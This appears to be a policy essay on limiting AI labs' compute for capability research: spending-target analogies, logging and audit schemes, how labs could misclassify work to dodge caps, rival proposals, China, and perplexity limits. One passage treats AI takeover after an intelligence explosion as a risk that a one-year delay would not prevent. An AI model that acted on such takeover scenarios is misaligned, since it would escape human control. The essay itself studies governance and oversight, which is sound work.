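At The Hague in June 2025, members adopted a new target of 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% has to go to core defence. Up to 1.5% can go to related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and strengthening the defence industry. Direct contributions to Ukraine's defence also count.

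Governments already pay for many of these things. A country that spends 2% on core defence and counts another 1.5% from its existing civilian budgets can report 3.5% without buying anything new. Italian ministers suggested in 2025 that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might qualify.

The agreement limits this problem by keeping the two categories separate, so spending on a bridge can't make up for a shortfall in spending on air defences. Labs could likewise report safety-only work separately from mixed work.

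### Moving compute away from capability work

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, distinguishes progress in making AI safe from the ability to restrain AI capabilities when safety requires it. A lab would set a minimum share for safety work to promote that progress, and a maximum share for capability work to promote restraint.

The most detailed proposal for a maximum comes from Dean and Larsen, who published it through the AI Futures Project in November 2026. They want labs to disclose how they use all their compute and then shift much of it away from capability research.

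A lab would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record its owner, the chips and time it used, its code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer use, the log would record the model, the amount of text and whether the lab later trained on the results. An auditor could then trace a chain of jobs that one agent started and find out what they were for.

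The lab would convert its chips into a common unit, which would prevent the trick with old chips, and would list idle compute separately. AI systems and people would classify the jobs. Any work that improved capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety.

The table shows Dean and Larsen's example of a lab before and after it moves compute. It has a separate entry for customer use that feeds back into training, because they count this use as part of the capability total.

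| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Capability total** | **66%** | **20%** |

If all the "other research" were safety work, safety's share of research compute would rise from about 6% to 37%, more than the one-third that Bengio and colleagues called for. But most of the freed compute goes to customers, so a lab could slow down a lot without having to find enough safety researchers to use all of it.

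#### Can an auditor check it?

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish these figures about every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 research projects that they didn't count as capability work. The projects would be chosen at random, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute that labs didn't count as capability work should have been counted, 30 independent draws would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth should have been, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capability work.

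They do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would put labs under strong pressure to cheat. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are using compute outside the company and misclassifying capability work, and they warn that both can happen without deliberate deception. They think additional auditing could bring the error as low as about 6% even under that pressure.

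If that means 6% of all compute, a lab that reported 20% for capability work might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. The same error would matter much more for a safety share, because a lab that reported 11% could be using anything from 5% to 17%. This is a good reason to audit the larger number, although the 6% is an estimate and nobody has tested it on a lab that was trying to cheat.

### What counts as capability work

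Any limit needs a definition that labs can't easily exploit. Westover and Sheffield say a good definition should meet three conditions: restricting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, it should still do so when companies rename or adjust their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project.

Counting everything a lab does as capability work would satisfy all three. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because it would let labs use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because public access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exemptions for safety work, product development or both if auditors find the narrower definition too hard to apply.

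They would rather count safety work as capability work by mistake than the reverse. Suppose a lab may use 20 units of compute for capability work. If an auditor wrongly counts a 3-unit safety project toward that limit, the lab has to cancel the project or give up 3 units of other work, which is a real but limited loss. If the auditor accepts a capability project as safety work, the lab can expand that project and start more like it, and the limit may soon do little to restrict capability work.

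This preference has a drawback, because some of the most useful safety research also improves capabilities. Work on a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would have to compete with the next product for scarce compute, while safety research with no commercial use would not. The rule could therefore push safety researchers away from problems that matter for the models people use.

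Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs very little compute as negligible. That makes the rule simpler, but a small experiment can sometimes lead to a much more efficient way to train models.

Another option is to stop distinguishing between kinds of research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development, rather than taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training. A lab couldn't evade such a cap by calling its work safety research, but its safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else at the lab for the limited compute.

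### Minimum shares that leave little for capability work

A government could also limit capability work by setting minimums for everything else. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests requiring labs to use at least 70% of their compute for serving customers and at least 25% for safety research. Together, these minimums leave at most 5% for capability work.

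To avoid arguments about what counts as safety, labs would have to publish the results of research done with the 25% of compute and, by default, the code. A lab that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Labs could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits.

The weakness is that labs might keep their best methods out of research they had to publish. This could matter a lot because a promising alignment method from Anthropic's first automated study barely helped when researchers tried it in the company's own training system. The AI Futures Project would let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, with auditors approving any further exceptions.

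It would also start with a safety minimum of around 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs used all of it for capability work. The minimum would rise to about 25% only if the research seemed to improve safety without improving capabilities too much. The group assumes in its modelling that a 25% safety allocation would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. Real capability effort would then be twice what the minimums seem to allow.

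Computing used to serve customers needs rules as well, because a lab could ask an outside company to generate training data with the lab's models and then buy the data. That computing would look like ordinary customer use. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

### A safety minimum and a capability cap at the same lab

In Gan's scenario, a lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The table compares a 15% minimum for safety, a 40% cap on capability work, and both together. The lab takes the extra safety compute from customers if only the minimum applies, and gives customers the freed compute if only the cap applies.

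| Rule | Capability | Safety | Customers | Safety compute per 100 units of capability compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45% | 10 |
| Safety minimum | 50% | 15% | 35% | 30 |
| Capability cap | 40% | 5% | 55% | 12.5 |
| Both | 40% | 15% | 45% | 37.5 |

Moving 10 percentage points of compute from customers to safety research triples the safety share, from 5% to 15%, but doesn't slow capability work. The cap does slow capability work, but the safety share stays at 5%. Someone who looked only at safety's share would see a big improvement in the first case and none in the second.

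In this example, the minimum helps safety research keep up much more than the cap does. A cap would have to cut capability work from 50% to about 17% to have the same effect on the ratio in the last column. But a cap also gives researchers more time before stronger models arrive, which extra chips can't always replace. A minimum is therefore better if safety research is short of compute, and a cap if it is short of people or time. Gan's model of who should give up compute for safety doesn't settle which to choose, because its result depends on how much customers lose from a delay.

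Capability work's share is not a reliable sign of a lab's commitment either. If a lab doubles its compute to serve a popular product, capability work can fall from 50% to 25% of the total without slowing down. A lab may also move chips from research to serving customers because its research is going badly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift compute from research to running its models. Leicht adds that cynics might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

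### Lost benefits

A cap could delay benefits as well as harms. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warn that slowing advances in AI is a serious step because those advances could bring new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour.

Giving the compute to customers reduces the loss. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share used to serve customers grows to more than two and a half times its earlier size, so people get more use out of existing models. But this doesn't help a patient who needs a drug that only a stronger model could discover.

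The Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests making the slowdown conditional. Policymakers would first specify when AI-run research is likely to pose severe risks. A lab that passed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from its most dangerous research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, partly because governments could implement it badly.

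Waiting for a threshold avoids most of the cost if the danger never arises. But someone has to recognise the threshold in time, and people already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated research. So it makes sense to build the logging and auditing systems before deciding whether to impose a cap. They would cost far less than a slowdown, and a government couldn't enforce a cap without them.

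### Foreign rivals

Another objection is that American labs would slow down while Chinese labs caught up. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese labs couldn't follow American work. Chinese labs train models on the output of American models, buy training data after its price has fallen, and copy ideas that others have shown to work. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy.

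ChinaTalk also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs. Suppose both countries' labs use 66% of their compute for capability work, and only the American labs cut their share to 20%. The American labs would still have almost five times as much capability compute as the Chinese labs. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

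There is little evidence on how much Chinese labs gain from copying, so these estimates could be off by months. They also support a temporary cap better than a permanent one. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. It expects that the United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead.

### Growth and efficiency

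A lab can also make progress under a cap by buying more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute recently doubled about every six months. At that rate, a lab that cut capability work from 66% to 20% of its compute would, after about ten months, be using as much compute for that work as it did before the cut. The lab would keep making progress, roughly ten months behind where it would otherwise have been.

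Dean and Larsen expect a similar delay from a stricter cap. They roughly estimate that limiting capability work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should therefore use it to agree on something more lasting.

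Better methods would weaken the cap further. If researchers learned to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, a lab limited to 20% could do what used to take 60%. The cap would slow some of this research, because testing new methods also takes compute, but people can still have good ideas when chips are scarce. The AI Futures Project points out that most of the extra time gained from a fixed percentage comes while models are still relatively weak, when it is least valuable.

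Leicht thinks limits on compute "seem fairly easy to game" and would combine them with limits on the speed of progress and safety standards that labs must meet before continuing. OpenAI has proposed limits based on a model's perplexity instead of the compute behind it. Perplexity falls as models improve, and labs would agree not to go below a certain level until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. According to Clubic's *OpenAI : voici comment l'entreprise veut freiner le développement de l'IA*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 on the company's scale and its latest models below 0.8.

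A lab could not get around this limit with a more efficient training method, because the resulting model would still have to stay above the agreed number. But a lab might be able to make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text. According to Pachocki, today's reasoning models grew out of research into an ability that GPT-4 already had.
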